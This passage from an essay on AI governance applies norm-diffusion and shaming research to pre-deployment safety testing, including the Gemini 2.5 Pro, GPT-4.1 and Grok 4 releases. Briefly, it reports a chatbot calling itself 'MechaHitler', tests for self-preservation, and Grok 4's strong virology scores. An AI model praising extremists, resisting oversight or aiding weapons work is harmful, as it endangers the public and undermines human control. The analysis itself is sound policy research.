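One third is also a weak predictor. Finnemore and Sikkink claim only that norms rarely tip below it, which leaves open how many norms reached a third and went no further. They say that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when they would. Such criteria may be hard to find because, as in Granovetter's model, the tipping point depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and most of that distribution stays hidden until people act. For norms written into treaties, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest using the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force as a proxy for the tipping point. But negotiators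 choose that number, so it may reflect how many they thought they could get.

In an experiment, researchers can vary the number of early adopters and hold other things constant, which historians cannot do. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept typing a different one.

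Each of the five trials had one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the members and one in which they made up at least 25%. The smaller minorities always failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% won over everybody. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one trial, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

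These clean results show that tipping points exist outside mathematics. Earlier estimates of the critical mass had ranged from 10%, in simulations of language, to 40%, in studies of women in organisations. But Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the critical mass is smaller when people remember fewer past encounters as they choose.

There are also more specific reasons not to apply the number to AI. The confederates in Centola's experiment were committed to the new name from the start, whereas the third of states in Finnemore and Sikkink's account includes every state that had adopted the norm, however half-heartedly. A developer whose safety framework contains an escape clause for fierce competition does not belong to a committed minority in Centola's sense. The participants also had no reason to switch names once everyone used the same one. Testing,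 however, costs money even when all developers do it, so a company that cares only about its own payoff still has a reason to skip it.

A tipping point is also hard to locate in a small group. With five developers, each one accounts for 20 percentage points, so adoption jumps from 20% to 40% when the second joins. That passes both 25% and one third in a single step, and nobody could say which of the two was the tipping point.

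### Critical actors

Counting adopters also gives each one equal weight. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that all states matter equally, and they call a state critical if its absence would undermine the norm's purpose. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade that followed. Both had also been indispensable to the first Geneva Convention 130 years earlier.

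Finnemore and Sikkink also call some states critical because of their moral stature. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, particularly in Africa, when it came out against land mines. This sort of influence is separate from the damage an actor can do by staying out, since a respected company with a weak model might sway many others even if its own tests prevented little harm. Granovetter's model can accommodate influence by giving some people more weight. In one of his examples, a man who will riot once half the crowd has joined sees 48 rioters among 100 people, which is too few. But 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in.

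A norm can cascade without the support of every critical actor. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States, which had first supported a ban, refused to sign the treaty. A land mine ban with a few holdouts still achieves much of its purpose, because each army that stops laying mines spares the people who would have stepped on them, whatever other armies do. Testing by individual companies also does some good, but part of its purpose is to keep a model that can help with a biological weapon from reaching the public unexamined. One untested release could defeat that purpose even if every other company had adopted the norm, particularly if the developer publishes the weights. The critical actors for AI testing therefore include the developers of the most capable models and those who publish the weights of models nearly as capable.

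### Counting AI developers

The best count of published safety frameworks is METR's. Its first version, in August 2024, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 update covered twelve companies, adding Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which by then had twenty signatories.

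METR also recorded which of nine common elements each policy contains, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment. Researchers can use its list to tighten the definition of adoption in steps and count how many companies still meet it.

| What counts as adoption | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories | Share of the 12 with a policy |
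|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% | – |
| Published a safety framework | 12 | 60% | 100% |
| Policy sets the timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Policy also has capability thresholds, aims to draw out a model's full abilities, and sets conditions for halting deployment | 7 | 35% | 58% |
| Policy contains all nine elements | 6 | 30% | 50% |

If the tipping point is a third of the signatories, the norm reaches it in every row but the last. The last two rows differ by one company, Amazon, whose policy lacks conditions for halting development. Halting development is a separate matter from testing before release, so whether the norm has reached the tipping point depends on what we judge the norm to include.

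Even the second row's count of twelve is debatable. METR notes that the frameworks from Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to unlawful discrimination. These are serious harms, but a company could test for all of them without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. If only policies on catastrophic risks count, the number of adopters may be ten or eleven.

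The choice of denominator matters just as much. The twenty signatories had all agreed to publish a framework, so the adoption rate among them shows how many kept that promise, but not how far the norm has spread among developers who never made it. METR's list contains no Chinese company, although several Chinese developers release capable models whose weights anyone can download. Adding these developers to the denominator would lower every percentage in the table. If we instead counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on the grounds that Naver and G42 are too far behind to be making frontier models, adoption would be complete on every row.

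These denominators all have some merit, but a norm applies to actors with a given identity, so the denominator should be everyone with that identity, whether or not they accept the norm. For testing, that means every developer whose model is capable enough to be dangerous, including any that have never attended a summit. This group is hard to count because the tests are the main way to find out who belongs in it.

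External testing is harder to count. All twelve policies provide for some internal or external oversight, but a plan to involve outsiders doesn't show that they tested anything. Two cases were on record by 2023, when ARC Evals examined GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to have allowed external testing by then, they made up 29% (two of seven) of the companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023. When eight more companies joined in September, the share fell to 13% (two of fifteen), although no company had tested any less.

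The model release is a more natural unit to count than the company, because a developer decides about testing again with each model and may use outside testers for one release but not the next. The most informative figure would be the share of major releases that outsiders tested. Calculating it requires a record of each firm's models, not just a list of firms.

Counts of published frameworks will also be harder to interpret after 2025. METR finished its update just before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities. A higher count in 2026 could reflect a stronger norm or companies obeying the law.

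### Cascade or common cause

The number of published policies rose from three to twelve in sixteen months. Companies can all move at once without paying attention to each other, so a rise this fast isn't necessarily a cascade. Granovetter borrows an illustration from Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas when a shower begins because they are responding to the rain. Companies publishing safety frameworks were responding to a shared deadline. Every Seoul signatory had promised to publish by the summit of February 2025, so some of them would have published around then even if they had never looked at a competitor's policy.

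An S-shaped adoption curve doesn't prove that adopters influenced one another, because a steady change can produce the same curve in a population of people who differ. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the example of a product whose price falls at a constant rate. If the amounts people are willing to pay follow a bell curve, the number of buyers rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off, even if no buyer influences another. Pre-deployment testing may spread the same way. As evaluators publish ready-made tests, testing may become cheaper and more developers may find it worth doing, so the number of adopters could follow an S-shaped curve without any peer pressure.

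Better evidence comes from examining who adopts and whether that changes over time. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker did this in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), a study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced patronage, in which politicians gave city jobs to their supporters, with hiring by examination and protection from political dismissal. They found that where the state did not require reform, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted early. Large cities, which had more to administer, and cities with a larger middle class tended to adopt first. These characteristics no longer predicted adoption among later cities. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that cities had begun to adopt the reform because people had come to expect it of a proper city government.

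The reasoning is attractive because it offers a way to measure a cascade. If cities adopt a practice to solve a problem, those with the problem should adopt it more often than those without. If they adopt it because everybody expects them to, that difference should fade. But the difference can also fade for other reasons. Once the neediest cities have reformed, the rest may be too similar for any characteristic to predict much. The researchers may also have measured the wrong characteristics.

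Evidence supports that last possibility. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual*, analysed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that when and where reform happened depended largely on state and city factors, including whether the state had its own merit system, how the city elected its council, how long officials served, and the city's size and region. This doesn't rule out imitation, but it leaves less for imitation to explain. In 1939, Congress created a clear common cause by requiring state and local governments to use merit systems for staff who administered certain social security, health and unemployment funds. A city that reformed to comply made the curve steeper even if other cities hadn't influenced it.

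For AI developers, the equivalent of a city's needs is the danger their own models pose. The early policies came from three companies at the frontier, and later ones came from several companies well behind it, including Naver, whose policy covers loss of control even though its models were never the most likely to escape human control. Tolbert and Zucker would expect this pattern in a cascade. But Naver is South Korean, and its government co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the company may have been responding more to its government than to its peers.

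To separate these influences, a researcher has to measure the outside push and see what remains after accounting for it. The best-known example comes from medicine. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities took up a new antibiotic, tetracycline. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became a standard demonstration that new practices spread through social networks. But when Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data on 125 of these doctors, using added advertising figures to control for marketing, the apparent contagion between doctors disappeared.

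They had good reason to suspect marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year. 57% of doctors said drug company salesmen had first influenced them, and 7% named colleagues. Colleagues became more important later in the decision, and 20% of doctors credited them with the most influence. But tetracycline closely resembled drugs that doctors already used, had fewer side effects, and showed its results quickly, so a doctor could find out whether it worked by trying it on a patient, without asking anybody.

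In other circumstances, contagion remains after such controls. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) followed doctors deciding whether to prescribe a new drug for a chronic and potentially fatal viral infection. It used records of sales calls to individual doctors and maps of which doctors discussed cases with each other or referred patients to each other. It found that doctors influenced each other even after allowing for marketing and for changes that affected all doctors at once. This drug was a much riskier choice than tetracycline, since its benefits took a long time to appear and experts disagreed about the best treatment.

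In this respect pre-deployment testing is more like the second drug. A developer that tests a model and releases it without incident rarely learns whether the tests prevented anything, so it has reason to look at what its competitors do. That makes peer influence plausible, though a finding about doctors is only indirect evidence about companies. Iyengar and colleagues also found that heavy prescribers of the drug influenced their contacts more than light prescribers did. If companies are similar, a developer that tests every model in depth will influence others more than one that has only published a policy, which is another reason to count levels of adoption separately.

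The equivalent of Lederle's mailings would be everything that pushed many developers towards testing at the same time, including summit deadlines, new laws and CAISI's testing agreements with several companies. Anyone who claims that testing cascaded from one company to the next has to identify something about its spread that these pushes don't explain.

### What a handful of firms can show

Statistical controls of this kind need many cases. Van den Bulte and Lilien had 125 doctors, and Ruhil had 252 cities under different state laws. The frontier AI industry has perhaps twenty relevant companies, and most of them faced the same summit deadline. A regression could not separate the deadline's effect from the influence of earlier adopters, because both grew stronger over the same period for all the companies.

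Chance also affects small groups more than people might expect. Granovetter imagines a city in which exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 that gather at random. A crowd that matched the city perfectly would end with everyone rioting. But 37% of crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one person who starts and nobody willing to go second. Just over half therefore end with one rioter or none. A group of five or ten AI companies is much smaller than these crowds, so even with a perfect history of how they adopted testing, we could infer little about what a slightly different set of companies would have done.

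Researchers cannot safely infer thresholds from the order of adoption. If they assign the fifth company to adopt a threshold of four simply because four companies adopted before it, the model will reproduce the history it came from, whatever the true causes were. Granovetter calls this tautological and describes how David Dozier, then a doctoral researcher at Stanford, tried to avoid it. Dozier had records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The predictions beat standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and did worse when they explained less. Even the successful predictions need caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women made their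 decisions. Researchers studying AI companies have only one industry to observe, so they have no others on which to check a prediction.

A few companies can provide detailed evidence. If a developer refused to test when two rivals did but began once four did, its threshold was three or four, provided that nothing else relevant changed in between. Internal documents could show whether its managers discussed those rivals or a forthcoming law. If a company kept testing after its competitors had stopped, its decision did not depend on their example. Companies sometimes name their influences. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had set out to persuade developers, with the idea for its first policy. That is good evidence of how the idea spread, although it did not come from a competitor.

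## Peer pressure and the change in advocacy

Norms spread through more social pressure than prescribing habits do. A doctor who copies a colleague's prescription is mostly responding to information, and nobody needs to criticize those who don't. Finnemore and Sikkink think "contagion" is too passive a metaphor for a norm cascade, because those who have adopted a norm actively press the holdouts to follow. They take a list of tools from Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics: emulation of heroes, praise for those who conform and ridicule for those who deviate. Between governments, diplomats usually deliver the praise and censure.

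By 2025, a company that released a leading model without a system card could expect complaints from reporters, legislators and researchers at rival companies. The effect of these complaints depended on what the company wanted from the people making them.

### Why companies might give in

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for yielding to peers: legitimation, conformity and esteem.

A government that others call a rogue loses trust abroad. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it also loses legitimacy at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. For an AI company, the equivalent of citizens is regulators, who can replace pledges with rules, and customers, who can buy from someone else. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that it invites outsiders to test its models partly to build trust in its evaluations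 and safeguards. Customers can also learn about a model from whoever resells it. In its catalogue entry *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns buyers that it found xAI's model less aligned than others it offers in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content, and refers them to xAI's model card. Microsoft still offers the model, so the penalty is mild.

Conformity is the wish to belong. Finnemore and Sikkink cite experiments in which people gave objectively wrong answers to avoid contradicting a group, and note that people rely on the group even more when the facts are ambiguous. How much testing is enough is ambiguous, so a developer has good reason to look at what its rivals do. But rivals' behaviour can lower a developer's standards as well as raise them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that some of its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations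 provided similar protection. In April 2025, Fortune reported criticism of a new clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Esteem is a more personal motive, because leaders want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. Campaigners put pressure on them by publicising gaps between their words and actions. In a company, the opinion of staff and recruits also matters, because they can work elsewhere. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014, so a missing safety report ought to embarrass him more than most leaders.

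It may not, because people can relieve that discomfort by changing their attitude instead of their behaviour. One former xAI employee told The Decoder's source that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the lack of safety standards. Another said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. If that is accurate, a less restricted model might earn him esteem from the audience he cares about, whatever researchers at Anthropic think. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their status to adopt new norms most eagerly, and they cite research suggesting this is why Japan was more open than Germany to endorsing refugee norms. By that reasoning, a newcomer such as xAI should have been especially keen to publish safety reports, provided it wanted to belong to the same group as the established developers.

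An outsider can rarely tell from a single decision which motive a company has, but the motives should produce different patterns over several decisions. A company that wants legitimacy will respond when regulators or large customers are watching, one that wants to conform will act when its rivals do, and one that cares about esteem may give in to its own researchers before the public hears of any dispute.

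### From persuading to monitoring

Before a norm is widely accepted, its advocates have to argue that it is right and practical, as Shevlane and colleagues did for testing in 2023. Once companies have promised to test, advocates can instead check whether they keep the promise, which takes less moral argument and more record-keeping. The Red Cross made the same change after the first Geneva Convention.

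*Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, is a good example. It quotes two of the promises Google made in Seoul, then lists by date what the company released, published and told reporters between March and June 2025, with links to archived copies of the documents. It explains why AI might be dangerous but hardly argues that Google should test its models, because Google had already agreed to.

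Other advocates compare companies with each other. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a periodic AI Safety Index. One of its indicators, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), records which outsiders tested a company's model, which version they saw and what they looked for. For example, it lists that UK AISI had access to an early snapshot of an Anthropic model in September 2025 to study threats such as self-preservation. This gives managers at other companies a more specific example to match than an essay on responsibility would.

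*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), edited by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the best-known account of how this sort of pressure changes a violator. It studies eleven countries, including Chile, South Africa, Indonesia and Poland, and proposes a "spiral model" with five phases. The last column of this table extends those phases to AI developers.

| Phase | What the government does | What campaigners do | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
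|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repression | Abuses rights while keeping most outsiders ignorant | Gather evidence and try to attract foreign attention | Releases untested models, and nobody asks |
| 2. Denial | Rejects criticism as interference in its internal affairs | Publicise abuses and lobby other governments | Replies that testing is nobody else's business |
| 3. Tactical concessions | Frees some prisoners or makes promises to relieve the pressure | Use the concessions to demand more | Publishes a brief report after complaints |
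| 4. Prescriptive status | Ratifies treaties, changes its laws and routinely appeals to the norm, even if abuses continue | Hold it to its own rules | Adopts a safety framework and cites it in its defence |
| 5. Rule-consistent behaviour | Complies out of habit | Watch for relapses | Tests every model without prompting |

Denial counts as progress in this model because a government that replies has conceded that someone is entitled to an answer. Local activists whom the government ignores pass information to organisations abroad, which persuade other governments to apply pressure. The third phase is the most precarious. The government may crack down again once attention fades, but its concessions also give the domestic opposition room to organise. Government leaders, who perhaps made their promises cynically, then have to keep explaining themselves in the language of human rights, a process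 Risse and his co-authors call self-entrapment.

AI developers did not go through these phases in order. Most leading developers made public promises before anyone had shamed them, so they started in something like the fourth phase. Companies also have no domestic opposition that can vote out their leaders, although their researchers can talk to the press or resign. The idea that applies best to AI companies is self-entrapment. A company that has signed a commitment can no longer easily say that testing is unnecessary, so it has to argue that the commitment means something else.

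Waltz described praise as well as shaming. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the 1997 treaty banning land mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which both gained support quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. She argues that governments joined the early cascade because they wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it, and that copying peers and shaming laggards mattered less at that point. She also thinks that the great powers' opposition helped the new norms start spreading, and that such cascades start earlier than the usual theory predicts.

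Petrova's argument suggests that advocates should give an early adopter of external testing some public credit rather than move straight on to its faults. The comparison with land mines is limited, though, because a middling state could become a leader by giving up its own mines, while a middling AI company that earns similar praise does little about an untested model from the company at the frontier.

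### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lawmakers' letter

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on safety testing. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But TIME pointed out that, days before her statement, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

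The first objections came from the press and from policy experts. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken the promises it made to the White House and in Seoul. A week later, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations, reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned external testers without naming them.

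PauseAI took up the case four months later. On 29 August it published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they asked Google to

- define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible,
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release, and
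- name the government bodies and other outsiders involved in testing, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It then told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the 25 March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, but they set no deadline for doing so. PauseAI claimed only that Google's late model card violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It had a stronger case that Google broke the promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Google could have kept that promise by answering that no government had tested the model before release, but it did not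 answer when Fortune asked directly in April.

The letter cannot have caused the longer model card, because Google had already published it in April. It probably did help prompt the admission about UK AISI, because Google had earlier ignored a request for the same information. In November 2025 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave a separate account of that model's severe risks. The following month Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3. This was roughly what the lawmakers had wanted, though Google might have done it anyway.

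### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one, because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported objections from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group. Adler described system cards as the industry's main tool for telling people what safety testing a company has done, but noted that they were voluntary. Woodside argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important.

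OpenAI's excuse is better than Google's in one respect. The norm applies to the most capable models, and nobody expects a system card for every small update. If OpenAI had tested a stronger model thoroughly, it could reasonably have concluded that a weaker one posed less danger. But OpenAI decided for itself whether GPT-4.1 was capable enough for the norm to apply. A weaker model can also have weaker safeguards, and a test of o3's safeguards is weak evidence about GPT-4.1's.

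A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with a subset of its test results that it promised to update periodically. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* notes that the page covered GPT-4.1. OpenAI thus published some results without conceding that it should have published a system card. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI published its results for two Claude models beside those for its own, including GPT-4.1. These tests came too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, but they let a competitor look for faults that the developer might have missed or preferred not to mention.

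### Grok 4 and criticism from rivals

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card and no explanation. The company had signed the Seoul commitments the year before. An earlier version of its chatbot had just praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", so safety researchers were already paying attention.

This time people at rival companies led the public criticism. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's Grok release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document the findings. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Barak named Anthropic, Google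 DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies that publish system cards. Barak had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but insisted that "it's not about competition".

His hesitation was sensible, since readers might well suspect a rival's motives. But rivals know what testing involves and can say with authority what is normal in the industry. Their criticism is also better evidence of a norm than PauseAI's, because researchers at two competing companies were appealing to a standard that their own employers had not always met. An outsider could quote them the next time either employer fell short.

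xAI did not answer questions for Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said it was false that the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, but gave no results. He did not say that such tests were unnecessary.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reports results that show why people had wanted to see them. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% on the web, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding errors in biological protocols, it scored 47% and 44% respectively, compared with 38.4% for experts. Marks had asked in July whether the company's tests would seem to call for additional safeguards. Evidently they did, since xAI responded to these abilities by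 installing filters against help with biological and chemical weapons.

xAI gave no date for the filters. It reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its own tests, whereas an anonymous researcher who tried Grok 4 soon after release had found "no meaningful safety guardrails". The two may have used different requests, or xAI may have added most of the protection after the public already had the model. Nobody outside the company can tell from the card, which is a good argument for publishing one on time.

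| Release | Released | First published safety results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Safety Evaluations Hub, 14 May | 30 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | At least 42 days |

The last delay may have been longer, because TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4. xAI either posted the card after the date printed on it or posted it so quietly that reporters missed it.

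xAI's later record is mixed. Shortly after publishing a new safety policy in August 2025, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of that policy, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. But it did go on publishing cards, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April, and for both it reused the refusal test it had built for Grok 4. In August 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company stated that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful. The card still has sections on hacking, biology, chemistry and resistance to attacks on its safeguards. It reads as though the company had accepted the form of the norm and found a commercial use for it.

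Marks and Barak don't deserve all the credit. The Grok 4 card mentions customers in the European Union, where legal duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply that same month. xAI (2025) declared in its December framework that it complied with California's new law. Public criticism and legal deadlines arrived close together, so the timing doesn't show how much each influenced xAI.

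### Ratings as a form of pressure

A rating covers every company on its list, including those that have done nothing newsworthy, whereas most public criticism follows a scandal. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, an independent panel judged eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute also sent the companies a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time.

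Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and a company may do it only to get a better grade, but by answering it accepts that the institute may ask. The panel put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so each company could see whom it was being compared with. In the full report, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers credited xAI and Meta with meaningful steps towards structured safety frameworks, but criticised xAI's framework for covering few risks and Meta's for setting its threshold for action too high. This mix of praise and specific criticism is close to what Petrova's work would support.

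Ranking companies against their peers can make a whole industry look better than it is, because one company always comes first. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that judged Anthropic, the panel's top-ranked company, by a different standard. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

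Ranking Anthropic among the best is consistent with finding its strategy inadequate, because a company can be safer than its rivals without being safe. But the two judgements create different incentives. A company can improve its rank by testing more than its competitors do, but more testing would not by itself give it a way to control such a system. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants and were still lobbying against binding safety standards.

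A poor rating is also weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. A month before the index came out, the chief executive of Z.ai, one of the poorly rated companies, joined more than 120,000 people in signing a call for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Signing required very little of Z.ai, but to earn a better grade it would have had to test more systematically and disclose more.

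### Does shaming work?

None of these episodes has a control group. Better evidence comes from other fields, where researchers could compare many governments or companies.

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It compares how often the United Nations, Amnesty International and the news media publicised a government's human rights abuses with how that government later behaved. Governments often improved political rights after the publicity, but they rarely reduced political terror (killings, torture and disappearances), and some increased it. One reason she gives is that a government can hold an election or change a law more easily than it can control every policeman and soldier. Another is that a government that has allowed an election under pressure may use violence to avoid losing it.

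Campaigners tend to criticise governments whose abuses are getting worse, so shaming can look useless or harmful when it isn't. Statistical controls for earlier repression reduce this problem but don't remove it. The difference between types of abuse is harder to explain this way, because the same governments received the same publicity and improved on one type but not the other.

A published document, such as a model card, is the AI equivalent of a new law. Management can order one in an afternoon and everyone can see it, whereas good testing takes many people weeks of work that outsiders see little of. Hafner-Burton's findings suggest that shaming would produce documents more reliably than better tests, and the episodes of 2025 fit this fairly well.

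Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, found more encouraging results among companies. They studied several hundred American firms and the environmental ratings that KLD, a research firm, produced for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD greatly expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, giving many firms their first rating. It chose the new firms mainly by stock-market size, so their selection didn't depend on whether their pollution was about to change. Using the toxic emissions that firms had to report to the US government, Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor initial ratings went on to improve more than other firms. The difference came mostly from firms in highly regulated industries and those that still had cheap ways to improve.

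Both conditions are relevant to AI developers. In 2025, a developer with no system card could improve with little effort by publishing tests it had already run, while one that already published long cards would have needed more work for each further improvement. Regulation was also coming in California and the EU. The comparison fails on measurement, because Chatterji and Toffel could check emissions against legally required figures, whereas those who rate AI developers depend heavily on company documents and survey answers. A poor grade might therefore lead a company to write better answers without changing anything else.

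### The costs of pressure

Advocates and lawmakers tend to put pressure on the companies within their reach. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. British lawmakers had little influence over xAI, which seemed to have published nothing about Grok 4 by then.

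Publishing a long system card also gives critics more chances to find a worrying number or a missing test, whereas a company that publishes nothing can be criticised only for its silence. If the more open company gets worse headlines, its managers will learn to disclose less. Campaigners can reduce this risk by treating silence as the worse offence, as Marks did when he distinguished xAI from Google and OpenAI. A strict requirement to publish on release day may also lead staff to rush the evaluations, unless the company is willing to move the release.

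Another danger is that advocates give up persuading too early. When they turn to monitoring, they assume that companies have accepted the rule, but a signature is weak evidence of that. A company that publishes a card to stop complaints may cut back once they stop, since nobody has convinced its leaders that the tests are worth running. In 2025 even willing companies disagreed with their critics about when deployment begins and which models count as frontier. PauseAI's list of dates could show that Google had been slow, but someone still had to argue for a definition of "experimental."

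Insiders and outside campaigners can also undermine each other. A safety researcher inside a company might tell managers that keeping a voluntary promise will earn public trust. Miller, who organised a letter about a broken voluntary promise, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation. He may well be right, but managers who believe him have less reason to expect any reward for keeping the next promise. Insiders can in turn make campaigners who want more look unreasonable by presenting a modest policy as a great advance.

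Outside radicals can help moderates too. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines 1984) found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organisations in the United States rose in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent, apparently because donors preferred to deal with the moderates. An AI company that fears a campaign for a halt may likewise become more willing to listen to its own researchers about testing, if it expects the concession to calm some of its critics.

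## Government agreements and law as causes of adoption

Like rivals and campaigners, a government can embarrass an AI company, but it can also fine the company, buy its products or take them off the market. By 2026 the United States, the European Union and China had all used law or official pressure to influence how developers release models. A company that tests its models under such pressure may be following its peers, obeying officials, or both.

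### Coercion, imitation and professional training

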